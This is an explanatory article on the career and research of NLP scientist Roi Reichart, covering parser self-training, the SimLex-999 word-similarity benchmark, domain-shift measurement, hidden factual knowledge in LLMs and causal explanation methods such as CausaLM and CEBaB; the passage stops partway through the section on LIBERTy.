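# Roi Reichart: career and research in natural language processing

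## Who is Roi Reichart, and what did he work on before the Technion?

Roi Reichart is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the study and building of computer systems that handle human language. He is a professor at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, where he directs the NLP research group and co-edits one of the field's main journals, according to his faculty profile, *Reichart Roi*. His current interests include methods that work across different kinds of text and different languages, causal ways of interpreting models, and the use of language data in psychology and neuroscience.

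Much of Reichart's early work concerns parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence by identifying which words form a phrase and how the phrases fit together. Annotations are labels that people attach to text so that researchers can train or test a system on it. In supervised learning, a system learns from annotated examples, while in unsupervised learning it has only raw text. Semi-supervised learning combines a small amount of annotated text with a lot of raw text. Reichart's early work predates large language models (LLMs), the systems trained to predict text that underlie modern chatbots.

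Reichart received his doctorate from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2010. The computer science bibliography dblp, in *Roi Reichart*, lists his thesis as "Semi-supervised natural language acquisition". Ari Rappoport, also of the Hebrew University, co-wrote all seventeen conference papers it lists for Reichart up to 2010. According to the Technion, Reichart held postdoctoral fellowships at MIT from 2010 to 2012 and at Cambridge from 2012 to 2013. He joined the Technion in July 2013.

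### The cost of annotated text

Many of the best language systems of the 2000s were supervised, so they needed annotated training data. In *Research Statement*, a summary of his work from the MIT years, Reichart explained that this was a problem because grammar takes a lot of work to annotate. Labeling an email as spam or not spam takes one decision, but annotating a sentence for a parser means drawing a whole tree, with a decision at every phrase, and annotators make mistakes. The usual training set for English parsers contained almost 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

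A parser trained on those sentences did well on other newspaper text but markedly worse on substantially different text. This is domain shift, a difference between the kind of text a model is trained on and the kind it is used on. Nobody could afford to annotate a new treebank (a collection of hand-parsed sentences) for every kind of writing on the web. Reichart also complained that the annotation schemes often rested on arbitrary decisions and treated some structures in detail and others briefly, so different choices would have suited many applications better.

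Raw text, meanwhile, was nearly free. Most of his work up to 2012 tries to get something out of it.

### A parser that learns from its own output

The crudest way to use raw text is to let the parser annotate it. Reichart and Rappoport (2007), in *Self-Training for Enhancement and Domain Adaptation of Statistical Parsers*, did so in three steps:

1. Train a parser on a small "seed" of hand-annotated sentences.
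2. Run it over several thousand raw sentences and keep every analysis, good or bad.
3. Add those analyses to the seed and train the parser again, once.

Self-training might be expected to entrench a parser's mistakes, because the parser is retrained on its own output. Eugene Charniak had gained nothing from it in 1997 with a seed of 40,000 sentences, and neither had Mark Steedman and colleagues in 2003 with a seed of 500. David McClosky and colleagues succeeded in 2006, but they had a large seed and a second program that re-ranked the parser's guesses.

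Reichart and Rappoport used Michael Collins's parser, a standard statistical parser that scores a candidate tree by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. They started with seeds of 100 sentences, increased the seed size in steps of 100, and repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds. They measured the results by f-score, 2PR/(P+R), where precision P is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct and recall R is the share of the correct phrases that the parser found.

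On newspaper text, self-training halved the number of hand-annotated sentences the parser needed, from 600 to 300 for an f-score of 75 and from 1,400 to 700 for an f-score of 80. The saving fell to around 15% when the raw text came from the Brown corpus, a collection that includes fiction, humor and science writing.

More surprisingly, self-training let the parser reach 72 on the Brown corpus with fewer annotated newspaper sentences than it otherwise needed from the Brown corpus itself. It needed 800 newspaper sentences with self-training on raw Brown text, compared with 1,400 newspaper sentences or 1,000 Brown sentences without self-training. This advantage disappeared at a score of 74, which took 1,300 newspaper sentences with self-training and 1,200 Brown sentences without it.

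Steedman's team had failed with nearly the same parser and data. They had worked in small rounds, parsing 30 sentences at a time and keeping the 20 with the highest confidence scores. Poor confidence scores might have explained the failure, so Reichart and Rappoport reran the procedure but picked the best parses by comparing them with the human annotation. This still did not help, and taking the best 2,000 of 3,000 sentences at once helped only a little. They concluded that the quantity of data was a major factor and that filtering for quality hardly mattered.

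They also asked when self-training is worth the risk, and found that a useful signal was how many of a sentence's words never occur in the seed. With very few such words, the retrained parser almost never did better or worse than the original. At 50 unknown words, it did better about 55% of the time and worse about 45% of the time. The number of unknown words therefore helps predict whether self-training will change the result.

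All of these savings come at the low end of accuracy. Self-training with 700 sentences reached a score of 80, while a comparable parser with the full newspaper training set scored 89 to 90. The savings matter most to someone with a few hours of annotation time and a new kind of text, which is the case the paper addresses. Rotman and Reichart (2019) returned to self-training in *Deep Contextualized Self-training for Low Resource Dependency Parsing*, this time for neural parsers, which by then substantially outperformed their predecessors.

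### Sentences that are easier on the annotator

The common way to choose sentences for people to annotate was active learning, which selects the sentences whose parses are most uncertain. The best method of this kind, Rebecca Hwa's "tree entropy", used the parser's ranked list of possible trees for each sentence and chose the sentences where the probability was most spread out across those trees.

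Researchers scored such methods by counting the constituents (phrases) in the chosen sample, which treats every phrase as equally hard to annotate. In *Sample Selection for Statistical Parsers*, Reichart and Rappoport (2009) objected that sentences that are hard for a parser tend to be convoluted, which makes them hard for people too. They proposed counting nested structures. A phrase has nesting degree K if K other phrases are still open when it begins. In "Last week IBM bought Lotus", the noun phrase "Lotus" has degree 2 because the verb phrase and the sentence are both still open when it begins. Psycholinguists had long argued that deep nesting strains short-term memory.

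In the paper, Reichart and Rappoport propose two ways of choosing a sample without seeking out difficult sentences. In the first, annotators label a random batch, and a parser trained on that batch roughly parses the rest. An algorithm then groups the remaining sentences by the kinds of phrase they contain (15 groups, in the experiments) and draws from each group in proportion to its size, so that the sample resembles the whole pool. The second method uses vocabulary instead of grammar, searching for a set of sentences in which as many words as possible occur at least *t* times, since the parser needs several examples of a word to estimate its behavior. Finding the best such set is computationally intractable, so they wrote an approximate search.

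The table shows the saving, compared with choosing sentences at random, for the parser to reach a given f-score on newspaper text. "Deep structures" are those of degree 7 to 22.

| Method | All phrases, f-score 86 | Deep structures, f-score 86 | All phrases, f-score 88 | Deep structures, f-score 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree entropy | 16.9% | 3.6% | 15.8% | 8.1% |
| Grouping by grammar | 19.6% | 18.6% | 9% | 8.6% |
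| Vocabulary coverage | 9% | 8.9% | 14% | 14.1% |

No method clearly wins by the old measure. Tree entropy comes last in both cases by the new one, though at an f-score of 88 it trails grammar grouping by only half a point. The averages per sentence differ more: at an f-score of 86, a sentence chosen by tree entropy held 61% more deep structures than a random sentence, and one chosen by grammar grouping held 3.5% more. The new methods also took far less computing time. On a desktop computer of the time, vocabulary coverage took about an hour and grammar grouping 16.5 hours, while the parsing alone for tree entropy took 662 hours.

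The paper's weak point is the link between its measures and human effort, which Reichart and Rappoport took from psycholinguistics without timing any annotators. They acknowledged that the measures do not fully describe what annotators go through. Tree entropy also did best on shallow structures, so the conclusion depends on how much more effort a deep structure takes to annotate. The paper won the best paper award at CoNLL 2009, a conference on computational language learning, according to its organizer, SIGNLL.

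Reichart's doctoral work also included unsupervised learning, where he faced the problem of how to evaluate a program's output. A program that sorts words into grammatical classes from raw text alone might put "dog" and "house" in class 7, but that class comes without a label such as "noun". To score the program, researchers have to decide which of its classes corresponds to which human label, and different ways of matching them give different scores. By his own account, Reichart worked on two kinds of solution, one that explicitly matches classes to labels and one that uses measures from information theory to compare the two groupings without matching them. He used the measures to analyze existing algorithms and to suggest new ones.

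### MIT: letting sentences inform one another

A parser or a part-of-speech tagger (a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on) normally processes each sentence separately. Suppose a poorly trained tagger encounters the same unfamiliar word in ten sentences. In eight of them the context makes it clear that the word is a noun, but in the other two the tagger labels it a verb. If the tagger considered all ten sentences together, it could use the eight clear cases to correct the other two.

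At MIT, Reichart worked with Alexander Rush, Michael Collins and Amir Globerson on using consistency between sentences to improve parsing and part-of-speech tagging. Analyzing sentences together makes the search very large. If each sentence has thousands of possible analyses, every added sentence multiplies the number of combinations by thousands. Their 2012 paper, *Improved Parsing and POS Tagging Using Inter-Sentence Consistency Constraints*, handles this with dual decomposition, a general technique for splitting a large problem into parts that are easy to solve separately.

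In its general form it works as follows. Write every possible decision ("word 3 of sentence 5 is a noun") as a 0 or a 1, and make two copies of the whole list, *y* and *z*. Let f(*y*) be the ordinary parser's or tagger's score, added up over the sentences, and let g(*z*) be a score that rewards similar decisions in similar places. The goal is to maximize f(*y*) + g(*z*) on condition that *y* = *z*. That condition is what makes the problem hard, so drop it and charge a price *u* for disagreement:

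L(*u*) = max over *y* of [f(*y*) + *u*·*y*] + max over *z* of [g(*z*) − *u*·*z*]

The first part falls apart into one small problem per sentence, which the existing parser can already solve with slightly altered scores. The second part deals only with consistency. If the two copies come out the same, the search is over, and the answer is provably the best one for the whole set of sentences. If they differ, adjust the price, *u* ← *u* − α(*y* − *z*), where α is a small step size, and solve both parts again. Each adjustment makes the disputed choices less attractive to the copy that made them. (If the copies never agree, the guarantee is lost.)

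Reichart described the algorithm as one that could be added to any off-the-shelf sentence-level system, so the parser does not need to be rebuilt. He reported significant improvements for leading parsers and taggers when annotated training data was scarce. He had worked on the same problem in his doctorate, but here the additional help comes from the text the system is analyzing.

He applied similar thinking to event extraction, the task of pulling facts about events out of text. He and Regina Barzilay published *Multi-Event Extraction Guided by Global Constraints* in 2012. In his research statement, he describes work from this period on deciding jointly which event each part of a text describes and what each word contributes to it. In systems that make these decisions one at a time, early mistakes carry over into later steps.

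### Cambridge: SimLex-999

*SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014), the best-known product of Reichart's Cambridge years, came out after he had left. It tests whether a computer model can identify which words have similar meanings. The journal version followed (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2015). Felix Hill and Anna Korhonen were both at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, and Korhonen had been publishing with Reichart since 2012.

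Models of word meaning at the time represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Researchers tested them by checking whether words with nearby vectors were also words that people rated as close. The instructions for the most popular set of human ratings, WordSim-353, confused similarity with association. Car and bike are *similar* because both have wheels and carry people, whereas car and petrol are nothing alike but are *associated* because they appear together. In WordSim-353, coffee and cup scored higher than car and train, so a model lost points for correctly treating a cup as not much like coffee.

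The *SimLex-999* project website shows the difference with two word pairs, scored from 0 to 10. The pair "coast" and "shore" gets 9.00 in SimLex-999 and 9.10 in WordSim-353, while "clothes" and "closet" gets 1.96 in SimLex-999 and 8.00 in WordSim-353.

To build the test, Hill and colleagues took 900 word pairs from a psychological database in which people had written down the first related word that came to mind. These pairs are therefore all associated to some degree, so a model cannot do well by detecting association alone. They added 99 unassociated pairs by recombining the words at random. The final set has 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs, deliberately chosen to range from concrete to abstract.

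Then they paid 500 American native English speakers, hired through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, to rate the pairs with a slider. The instructions introduced similarity through synonyms and contrasted it with association, without formally defining it. The team used test questions during the task to check that raters still understood the concept. About 50 people rated each pair. The team dropped 99 raters who disagreed too much with the others or failed a test question, which left at least 36 raters for every pair.

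Hill and colleagues had another 100 people rate the old WordSim-353 pairs under the new instructions, and the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. This is good evidence that the wording of the instructions affected whether raters separated the two relations. But the instructions gave no guidance on pairs from the same category, such as knife and fork, and whether those count as similar seems to depend on how one looks at them.

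The models did badly. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means that the model orders the pairs exactly as people do and 0 means no relation at all. All three of these models had learned from Wikipedia text:

| Model | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (2012) | 0.623 | 0.098 |
| Collobert and Weston (2008) | 0.494 | 0.268 |
| Mikolov and colleagues (2013), known as word2vec | 0.655 | 0.414 |

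The model from Huang and colleagues scored nearly as well as word2vec on the old test but very poorly on the new one. Two human raters' scores correlated at 0.67 on average. Hill and colleagues treated this as a ceiling and concluded that models had plenty of room to improve.

A 2016 system soon exceeded the 0.67 ceiling. The project website lists it at 0.76, though it drew on two hand-built lexical databases as well as on text. The best score there for a model with only ordinary text in one language is 0.56, from a 2015 method by Roy Schwartz, Reichart and Rappoport. The ceiling was low to begin with, because a model's score compares it with the average of many raters. The fair human equivalent compares one rater with the average of the rest. That gives 0.78, which none of the scores on the website reaches.

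## What does his Technion group study, and who has worked in it?

Reichart joined the Technion as an assistant professor in 2013 and became a tenured associate professor in June 2019, according to the Technion. Its Hebrew profile of him, *רייכרט רועי*, now lists him as a full professor and his faculty's vice dean for computing. On January 1, 2023, the faculty changed its name from Industrial Engineering and Management to the Faculty of Data and Decision Sciences. Technion Canada quoted the dean, Rann Smorodinsky, as saying that after two decades of change, the old name no longer fit most of the staff and students.

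Reichart holds the Schmidt Career Advancement Chair in Artificial Intelligence and is a fellow of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. He also keeps a link with the University of Cambridge, whose Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence has a profile of him. According to the profile, he has been chief scientist for several companies, including Suridata, which the security firm Fortinet later bought, and has consulted for Yahoo, Gong and Meta.

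In September 2022, the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL, 2022) announced Reichart and Asli Celikyilmaz as new co-editors-in-chief. He is still listed among the 2026 officers of the ACL, which runs the journal. He is probably in his last weeks in the post, since the ACL's call for nominations gives his term as 2022–2026 and the society is seeking two new editors to start on January 1, 2027. The editors take turns assigning each month's submissions, which takes ten hours or more, and also recruit reviewers and settle disputes.

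According to an undated Technion profile from his years as associate professor, Reichart's group had 15 graduate students, and more than 20 others had already graduated. The profile also credits him with co-writing the most cited paper since at least 2015 in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, presumably the one on SimLex-999. A Hebrew web search for interviews with Reichart found only profile pages, and no statement by him on the risks of AI.

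### The students

Amir Feder wrote his doctorate under Reichart and worked closely with Uri Shalit. Feder, Reichart, Shalit and Nadav Oved created CausaLM, a method for measuring how a concept affects a language model. Feder had earlier studied economics, statistics and history. By December 2023 he was a postdoctoral fellow with David Blei at Columbia University, according to Bar-Ilan University's talk announcement *קולקוויום מחלקתי 27.12.23* (2023). He now supervises Omri Feldman's doctorate in computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, according to Feldman's personal page, *Omri Feldman*.

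Rotem Dror finished her doctorate under Reichart in 2020. She then worked with Dan Roth at the University of Pennsylvania until 2023 and is now an assistant professor of information systems at Haifa, according to the University of Haifa's *rotem dror*. Her thesis, which she describes in *About me*, covered algorithms for NLP and statistically sound ways to evaluate them. She has also set up an online clinic to help other researchers with their statistics. She and Reichart still publish together, and in 2025 they wrote about how to decide whether an LLM can replace human annotators.

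Nitay Calderon has led or co-led much of the group's recent work. In *Nitay Calderon*, a text from 2025 or later, he still describes himself as a doctoral candidate advised by Reichart. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, February 2026) lists his affiliations as Google Research and the Technion.

Zorik Gekhman came to research after three years as an engineer at Microsoft and four at Google. On his page, *Zorik Gekhman*, which seems to date from 2024, he calls himself a Technion doctoral student working with Reichart and an intern at Google Research. The February 2026 paper lists him under Google Research alone, so he may no longer be a student.

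### Domain shift: a worse model or harder text?

A parser trained on newspapers does worse on fiction, perhaps because it has learned patterns specific to newspapers, or perhaps because fiction is harder to parse whatever the training data. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the usual way of measuring domain shift cannot distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Reichart co-wrote the study, and its final version appeared in 2024.

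Take an invented example. A program that sorts reviews into positive and negative learns from book reviews. It scores 92 on new book reviews and 80 on airline reviews. The *source drop* compares the second score with the first: 92 − 80 = 12 points. That looks bad. Now train the same program on airline reviews instead, and suppose it scores only 83 on airline reviews. The *target drop* compares the book-trained program with this one: 83 − 80 = 3 points. The other 9 points are simply the difference between the two home scores, 92 − 83, because airline reviews are harder even for a program that has trained on them. In general:

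source drop = target drop + (home score on the source − home score on the target)

Either drop can be negative. Had the airline-trained program scored 78, the book-trained one would have beaten it on its own ground, with a target drop of −2. Calderon and colleagues name the four combinations:

| Name | Source drop | Target drop | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | positive | positive | The model generalizes poorly to the new domain |
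| Observed | positive | negative | The new domain is harder, and the model copes well |
| Unobserved | negative | positive | The new domain is easier, which hides a real loss |
| No challenge | negative | negative | The model does better than either home score |

If researchers test every pair of domains in both directions, the average source drop equals the average target drop, since each domain serves equally often as source and target. The choice of measure matters when they look at particular shifts, especially when they use "challenge sets". The examples in these sets are picked because they are difficult, so a large source drop is almost inevitable.

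To compute both drops, the team needed domains with enough annotated text to train and test on. They assembled seven tasks with five or six domains each. The tasks ranged from classifying the sentiment of reviews to summarizing Reddit posts about fitness, politics or relationships. The team then ran more than 14,000 domain shifts on 21 models. Some were fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further on annotated examples of the task. Others were few-shot LLMs, which were given only a few worked examples in the prompt. For these, a shift means the worked examples come from a different domain than the test.

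Fine-tuned models and few-shot LLMs both lost accuracy when the domain changed. Fine-tuned models did best in the domain they were trained on, but few-shot LLMs often overtook them in other domains and had smaller drops. Larger fine-tuned models scored higher and dropped less. More training data raised scores in both the source and target domains, but could slightly widen the drop by tying the model more closely to its source. Many large drops from source-domain scores reflected a harder target domain, and the team concluded that challenge sets exaggerate the problem of domain shift.

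The same distinction helps explain the 2007 self-training experiments. A parser trained and tested on the Brown corpus needed more training sentences than one trained and tested on newspaper text, and still scored lower. Brown text was apparently harder to parse, so domain shift probably did not cause all of the drop in score when a newspaper-trained parser was tested on it.

Measuring the target drop requires annotated text from the new domain, and someone who has plenty of that can train on it and avoid the shift. Calderon and colleagues accept this limit and call the target drop the more theoretical of the two measures. It helps researchers who want to know what went wrong. The finding that fine-tuned models outperform LLMs in the source domain comes from models that are now old, and it may not hold for current ones.

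### Facts that an LLM has but does not produce

LLMs learn most of their facts during pre-training, when they are trained to predict large amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune them to answer questions and follow instructions, using examples that may contain facts new to the model. Many researchers suspected that this teaches a model to hallucinate, or produce fluent but false statements, because it trains the model to state things it has no basis for.

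Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, including Reichart and Feder, tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used closed-book question answering, in which the model has no documents to consult, and varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained new facts. The model learned those examples much more slowly than examples consistent with its existing knowledge, but as it eventually learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly. Stopping training early should avoid much of this increase, because the model learns the new facts late. The team took the result as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use its existing knowledge more efficiently.

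*Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), which dblp lists under Gekhman, Reichart and six others, examines how much knowledge a model has to use. "Hidden" knowledge is knowledge that seems to be accessible through a model's internal workings but not through its answers.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* offers another reading, that the right prompt might bring out some of these facts. Reichart is not an author of the paper, but all five of its authors have published with him. The title refers to two reasons a model may give a wrong answer: it never stored the fact (an empty shelf), or it stored the fact but cannot retrieve it (a lost key). An ordinary accuracy score does not distinguish between the two.

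Calderon and colleagues separated them with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model has stored a fact, they show it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer would come and have it complete the sentence. In a second version, a question replaces the last sentence. Success on either task counts as storage. The model *knows* the fact only if it also succeeds on four questions without the passage: two direct ones (where did Oasis first play?) and two reverse ones (which band first played at the Boardwalk?), in different wordings. It gets eight attempts at each question and succeeds if more than half of the attempts that could be graded right or wrong are right. They tested 13 LLMs, each with and without "thinking" (reasoning before the answer), and collected about 4.5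 million responses.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall 25–33% of them. Thinking let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The difference between storage and recall was clearest for rare facts. The strongest models had stored these nearly as often as popular facts, within a few percentage points, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25%. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but they were just as good at picking the right answer to a reverse question from a list.

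Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on every task would appear to store 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even if its storage and recall were equally good. Real tasks about the same fact are not independent, so the true distortion must be smaller, but the reported gap is hard to interpret without an estimate of it. The result on reverse questions is more reliable because it does not depend on this way of counting. All the facts come from Wikipedia, which LLM developers are particularly likely to include in their training text, so the 95–98% figure is probably too high for facts in general.

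### Persuasion games

Since at least 2020, Reichart has worked with Moshe Tennenholtz on predicting people's decisions from the language involved. Much of this work concerns persuasion games, in which an expert sends messages to influence a decision-maker. A travel agent choosing a review to show a hesitant customer is in a similar position. The game repeats, so the decision-maker learns how far to trust the expert.

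Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, studied how to predict the customer's next choice when the agent is new to the model, which is harder than when the model has already seen people deal with that agent. They built a mobile app in which people played against artificial experts, and collected 87,000 decisions. They trained a prediction model on games with one set of experts and tested it on games with a different set. To reduce the risk that the model would learn the quirks of the experts in its training data, they added simulated games that covered the whole range of possible experts. The simulated decision-makers learned over time and reacted both to past events in the game and to the content of the reviews.

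Combining real and simulated games improved accuracy by 7.1% on the hardest 15% of cases. The journal version, whose authors include Tennenholtz and Reichart, appeared in TACL in 2025. The gain is useful for testing a new agent before customers use it. However, all the experts were programs, so the result does not show that the method can predict how people respond to a human persuader.

Simulations of people can also be misleading. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld, Dover, Reichart and Goldstein had LLM agents debate political topics from assigned points of view. The agents tended to drift toward the model's built-in bias, whatever side they were assigned, and the debates departed from well-established patterns among humans. When the team fine-tuned the model to change its bias, the agents' behavior changed with it. This is a good reason to supplement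 human decisions with simulated ones, as the persuasion study did, rather than replace them, and to test the outcome on real people.

### Brains, scans and the language of dementia

Reichart's work with scientists outside NLP includes neuroscience. He co-wrote *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), a paper with more than twenty authors. Nine people listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The team found evidence that the brain, like a language model, continuously predicts the next word before it arrives, registers surprise when it does, and represents words according to their context.

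Hazan, Gavrielov and colleagues (2024) worked on scarce annotation, an old problem of Reichart's, in a medical setting. They wanted to turn free-text radiology reports on Crohn's disease into structured data. The reports were in Hebrew, which LLMs tend to handle less well than English, and some findings were so rare that a model had few examples to learn from. The team had more than 10,000 reports from over 8,000 patients. Their method uses the regular structure of such reports, and it reached an f-score of 0.84, compared with 0.34 for ordinary fine-tuning. It helped most with the rare conditions.

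dblp also lists several papers by Reichart and clinical collaborators on suicide risk, including one on predicting it from social media images (2023) and one on digital markers of suicidality on YouTube (2025).

Lotem Peled-Cohen and Reichart reviewed more than 240 papers in *A Systematic Review of NLP for Dementia* (2025). Half of them dealt only with detecting the disease from clinical data. But a relative is often the first to sense that something is wrong, well before any clinic is involved, so in *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025), Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues studied what non-experts notice. They asked ordinary readers and LLMs to read transcripts of people describing a picture and judge by intuition whether each speaker was healthy or had dementia.

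To find out what the judgments were based on, they first had an LLM describe each transcript using a set of features that experts had helped choose. They then fitted logistic regressions, simple models that weight each feature by how strongly it is associated with a "dementia" verdict. They did this for the human judgments, the LLM judgments and the clinical diagnoses to compare the weights.

The human judgments were inconsistent and relied on a narrow set of cues, some of them misleading. The LLM judgments drew on more features and came closer to the clinical pattern. Both groups tended to miss real cases, which is the more worrying error if the aim is to get people to a doctor early. The comparison may favor the LLMs somewhat, because an LLM also extracted the features. A regression weight shows only that a feature and a verdict are associated. For instance, if speakers who pause a lot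 also use vaguer words, the regression may give weight to the pauses even though the vagueness swayed the reader.

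## How does the group explain what a language model does?

Much of Reichart's work in the 2020s tries to determine whether a concept in a text causes an LLM's output or merely occurs alongside the real cause. For example, suppose an LLM that screens job applications tends to reject people who mention a career break. The break itself may lower their scores, or these applicants may also have less experience, and the model may be responding only to that.

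A concept is a property of a text that people can name, such as the quality of service in a restaurant review. A counterfactual is a version of the text in which one concept changes, along with whatever that change would cause, and the rest stays the same. The concept's causal effect is how much the model's output changes between the original text and the counterfactual. An explanation is faithful if it matches what drives the output, whether or not it sounds plausible.

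### Changing only the service

Take an invented review: "The pasta was superb, but our waiter was rude." A model that predicts star ratings gives it 3.4. Change the ending to "and our waiter was charming", and the prediction rises to 4.2, so the effect of service on this review is 0.8 stars. Now do the same with three more reviews:

| Review | Predicted rating, bad service | Predicted rating, good service | Effect |
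|---|---|---|---|
| Superb pasta | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Burnt pizza | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Fresh fish | 3.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Cold soup | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.6 |

Comparing real reviews instead of rewriting them can exaggerate the effect of service on the model's prediction. If reviews praising the service get an average prediction of 4.4 stars and reviews complaining about it get 2.5, the difference is 1.9 stars, more than three times the causal effect. Most of that difference comes from the food, because restaurants with good service tend to have good food too. Researchers call a correlated influence like food quality a confounder.

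### CausaLM: training a model to forget

In 2021, programs could not reliably produce a counterfactual, a version of a text in which only one concept has changed. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) left the text as it was and instead changed the model's representation of it, the list of numbers into which the model converts the text. The paper's running example is a program that classifies political news as positive or negative. Articles about a controversial politician may also contain harsh adjectives, and either the politician or the adjectives could cause the program's classification.

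CausaLM uses BERT, an early language model from Google. To measure the effect of adjectives in this example:

1. Make a second copy of BERT and continue its usual training, which includes predicting missing words.
2. Meanwhile, train a small classifier to detect adjectives from the copy's representation, and adjust the copy so that this classifier fails. This is the "forgetting".
3. Train another small classifier to identify the politician, and adjust the copy so that this one succeeds. Otherwise information about the politician might disappear along with the adjectives.
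4. Train one news classifier on the original BERT and another on the copy, run both on the same articles, and compare their predictions.

The first three steps amount to minimizing a single quantity, where each L is an error and λ sets the strength of the forgetting:

L(usual training) + L(kept concept) − λ · L(forgotten concept)

The average effect over *n* texts is then

effect = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₖ |pₖ(xᵢ) − p′ₖ(xᵢ)|

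where pₖ(xᵢ) is the probability of class *k* for text *i* according to the classifier on the original BERT, and p′ₖ(xᵢ) is the probability according to the one on the copy. If "positive" falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and "negative" rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the effect on that text is 0.4.

To test the method against a known answer, the team deleted every adjective from a set of reviews and measured how much the predictions changed. The true effect was 0.397, and CausaLM's estimate was 0.385. A baseline that relied only on correlation gave 0.01, but part of that gap comes from how the figures are calculated. Adjectives make some reviews more positive and others more negative. The formula above counts every shift as positive, whereas the baseline averages the predictions first, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

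For gender and race, the team used template sentences such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" and swapped the names and pronouns. When gender and the label were almost uncorrelated, the true effect of gender was 0.086 and CausaLM estimated 0.125. Another method, which removes a concept without protecting correlated ones, estimated 0.313. For race, the true effect was 0.014 and CausaLM estimated 0.046, more than three times the true effect. Random differences between two separately trained classifiers could explain the overestimate, because those differences cannot cancel out.

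The copy was also useful in itself. When gender predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data, a classifier built on the copy got 97.1% right, compared with 92.4% for one built on the original.

CausaLM requires concept labels to train the small classifiers and a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, to choose what to keep. The graph is an assumption, and if the user overlooks a confounder, the confounder's effect ends up in the estimate. Each new concept requires another round of training. Because the method can only remove a concept from the copy, it cannot directly estimate the effect of changing rude service to friendly service. Feder and colleagues also had no dataset that combined natural text with precise counterfactuals, and called for one.

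### CEBaB: counterfactuals written by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of 15,089 original and edited restaurant reviews. The team, from the Technion, Stanford and Ghent, took 2,299 reviews from OpenTable and paid people to rewrite them. Each edit made one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) good, bad or unmentioned and kept the rest the same. Five people labeled the aspects of each text, and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the change the editor intended.

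With such pairs, the team can measure a concept's effect on any model by running the model on both texts and subtracting one output from the other. Changing the food from bad to good in a review raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and changing the service from bad to good raised them by 0.98. The same changes raised the ratings of a BERT model trained on the reviews by 1.90 stars for food and 1.42 for service, so the model gave service more weight than people did. To test an explanation method, the team had it estimate the change in the model's output from the original review alone, then compared the estimate with the actual change.

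Most methods did worse than a crude baseline, which finds a different review with the aspects that the edited review would have and uses the model's output for that review. CausaLM, Feder and Reichart's own method, did badly on this test, which they had helped to build, and did not come first on any of the three error measures. But CausaLM was at a disadvantage, because the baseline used predicted labels for all four aspects and the direction of the change, whereas CausaLM used neither and could estimate only the removal of a concept.

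### Counterfactuals from an LLM

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to rewrite a review, changing one concept while holding the confounders fixed. This avoids training a new representation for each concept, and the same rewritten texts can be used to explain any model. The user still has to assume a causal graph to know what to hold fixed.

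The team also proposed a minimum standard for explanations, *order-faithfulness*. If an explanation ranks one change above another, the first must have the larger effect on the model. They proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard, while methods based only on observed data can fail it. The proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals produce, on average, the same predictions as a real intervention would, which is not guaranteed when an LLM makes the edits.

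LLM calls are slow and expensive, so Gat and colleagues also developed a matching method, which searches for an existing review that resembles the counterfactual. They used ChatGPT's rewrites to train a text encoder, a model that places similar texts close together. It learned to place a review near its own counterfactuals and near real reviews with the right aspects, and far from texts in which the wrong thing had changed. Once the encoder is trained, matching requires no LLM and is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting.

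The table gives their average errors on CEBaB across five explained models, where 0 would be perfect:

| Method | One counterfactual or match | Average over ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on aspect labels (the CEBaB baseline) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value of the concept | 0.66 | 0.54 |

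Rewriting performs much better than the matching methods. Among those methods, averaging matters about as much as choosing well. Averaging ten random reviews (0.54) works almost as well as using one review picked by the trained encoder (0.52).

### LIBERTy: counterfactuals from a specified causal model

A human edit is still a guess at what the reviewer would have written. To avoid guessing, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) designed the process that produces the texts in *LIBERTy*. They wrote an equation for each concept that sets its value from the concepts that influence it and random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, a template for the structure and a persona with a few personal details. The team used a setting that removes randomness from the writing, so any difference between two texts comes from their inputs.

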